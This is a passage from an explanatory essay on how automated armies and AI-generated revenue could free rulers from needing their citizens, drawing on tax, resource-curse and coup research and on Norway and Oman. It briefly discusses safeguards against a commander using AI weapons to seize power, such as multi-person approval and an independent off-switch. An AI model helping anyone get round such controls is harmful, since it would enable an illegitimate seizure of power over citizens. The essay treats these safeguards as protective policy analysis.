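AI companies can refuse too, but a government can usually find another supplier. Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the department to designate the company a "supply chain risk", and OpenAI soon agreed to allow "any lawful use" of its products.

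Forethought proposes several safeguards, including buying military AI from several suppliers, requiring several people to approve orders to large groups of machines, and fitting an off-switch that doesn't depend on the AI. A more tentative idea is to forbid AI weapons from firing on a country's own citizens and leave any uprising to human soldiers. This would keep humans in the role where their ability to refuse orders matters most, without weakening the country against foreign enemies. But if the human force were small, a commander who broke the rule could use the machines to overpower it.

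### Rulers who do not need their people's taxes

Rulers also need money, and people who provide it can ask for something in return. Charles I of England governed without Parliament for eleven years, then recalled it in 1640 because he needed taxes to fight the Scots. In *Does Taxation Lead to Representation?* (2004), the political scientist Michael Ross studied 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that they tended to become more democratic when taxes rose relative to government services.

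Military service has also given ordinary people influence over taxes. In *Taxing the Rich* (2016), Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage studied twenty countries over two centuries and found that governments taxed the rich most heavily around the wars in which they conscripted mass armies. The top American income tax rate, for example, rose from 7 percent in 1913 to 77 percent in 1918. People accepted the argument that if the poor had to risk their lives, the rich should pay more, but nobody could make that argument about a war fought by robots.

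Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that states and companies invest in ordinary people both because people bring in taxes or profits and because they can threaten the powerful by voting or rebelling. A state that took its revenue from AI would lose the first reason, and the second would weaken if AI also replaced its soldiers and officials. Drago and Laine apply this to the claim that some jobs will stay human because people prefer it. They argue that even if parents still wanted human teachers, the state would no longer gain anything by funding schools.

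The name comes from the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies. Irwin and colleagues make the same comparison in their case for a token tax, and write that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Oman, which Drago and Laine use as an example of generosity.

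The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compared Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which each received slightly more than $8,000 a person in resource income between 1995 and 2014. The same autocrat had ruled each country since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, where a small circle around the president kept most of the money, they fell from 263 to 109.

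Eibl and Hertog explain the difference by the threats that rulers think they face. Oman's sultan came to power during a rebellion in the province of Dhofar and had good reason to win people over. This explanation suggests that oil money alone doesn't make a ruler neglect the public. But a ruler whose automated army could put down any rebellion would have less reason to prevent one by being generous.

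Other researchers doubt that oil harms democracy at all. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over long periods and found that they did not tend to become more authoritarian as they relied more on resources. Comparisons between countries may mislead because weak states often had poor governments before they had oil. Still, even oil states need some of their people to run the industry, the ministries and the army, so their history may understate the harm to democracy in a state that needed nobody.

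### Collecting taxes from the owners of AI

The argument that taxes stop mattering is about what firms would do. The claim that taxes could still share out the income makes a further assumption about what governments would do, and it depends on who controls force:

1. If wages shrink, most revenue has to come from the owners of AI and robots, through taxes or public shares in their companies.
2. The owners would rather keep the money, so the state must be able to find their income and make them pay.
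3. At present, the state relies on people to do this, from tax inspectors to police officers. If machines did the work, it would depend on whoever commanded them.
4. The commander would therefore decide whether the owners paid and who received the money.

| Who commands the machines | Whether the owners of AI pay | Who gets the money |
|---|---|---|
| An elected government that leaves office when it loses | Yes, if it can find the income | Whoever the voters choose |
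| A ruler whom nobody can remove | If the ruler wants them to | The ruler, and anyone the ruler favours |
| The owners of AI | Only if they choose to | Mostly the owners |

A government that controls its own police can still fail to tax income that goes to foreign companies. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) shows how this could happen in the United Kingdom. Suppose a British company takes in £100 million, spends £20 million on robots and power, and pays a foreign company £80 million to license its AI. The fee is deductible, so the British company has no profit and pays no corporation tax. A robot tax would apply to only part of the £20 million. A 10 percent levy on the AI company's British revenue would raise £8 million, and the study recommends either a levy of this kind or a tax on the money as it leaves the country.

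*AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) finds a similar gap in a model of European countries. If foreign investors own all the capital that automation adds, their income from it escapes the country's consumption tax and, if governments tax investors where they live, its capital tax too. The country can't send police to a foreign company's headquarters. It can threaten to shut the company out of its market, but by then its hospitals and factories may depend on the company's AI.

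Large AI companies would also gain some of the bargaining power that workers lost. A ruler who owns an oil field doesn't have to bargain for its revenue, but a government that depended on a few private companies for its revenue would have to keep them content. Taxes on companies supplied 11.5 percent of the average OECD government's revenue in 2022. Drago and Laine suggest watching whether governments' mix of revenue sources becomes more like an oil state's, which would be a sign that the curse is taking hold.

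Irwin and colleagues conclude that governments should pass a token tax before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. An early law would help by creating a tax office with access to the companies' records while voters still had influence. But a later government that no longer needed voters could repeal the law or keep the revenue.

### Institutions that outlast their causes

Democracies already spend heavily on people who contribute little tax or military service, most clearly pensioners. Governments fund their pensions and health care largely because pensioners vote and younger people expect the same treatment later. Most rich democracies also ended conscription decades ago without taking the vote away from people who no longer had to serve. Voting rights can therefore outlast some of the conditions that helped to produce them.

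Loyalty to institutions can last in the same way. Forethought says coups are rare in mature democracies because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. If enough officers and lawmakers felt that loyalty while the army was automating, they could insist on the safeguards. Forethought thinks countermeasures could make the danger very low if work on them starts now. It also expects safeguards to be weakest in a crisis, when the threat of war might rush an army into using machines that nobody had properly checked.

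Norway is the best evidence that a state can grow rich without needing its people's work and still share the money. Oil provides about 30 percent of its revenue, according to Drago and Laine, and it saves the proceeds in a fund that benefits everyone. The Democratic Republic of the Congo gets about a third of its revenue from mining, and nearly three quarters of its people live on less than $2.15 a day. The quality of the two countries' institutions might explain that difference, but the size of their resource income can't.

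However, Norway still gets most of its revenue from other sources, including taxes on its people's work, and its army and police consist of people. No democracy has yet had to share its wealth after it stopped needing its citizens as either taxpayers or soldiers. Norway was also already a settled democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it passed the law creating its fund in 1990, six years before it made the first deposit.
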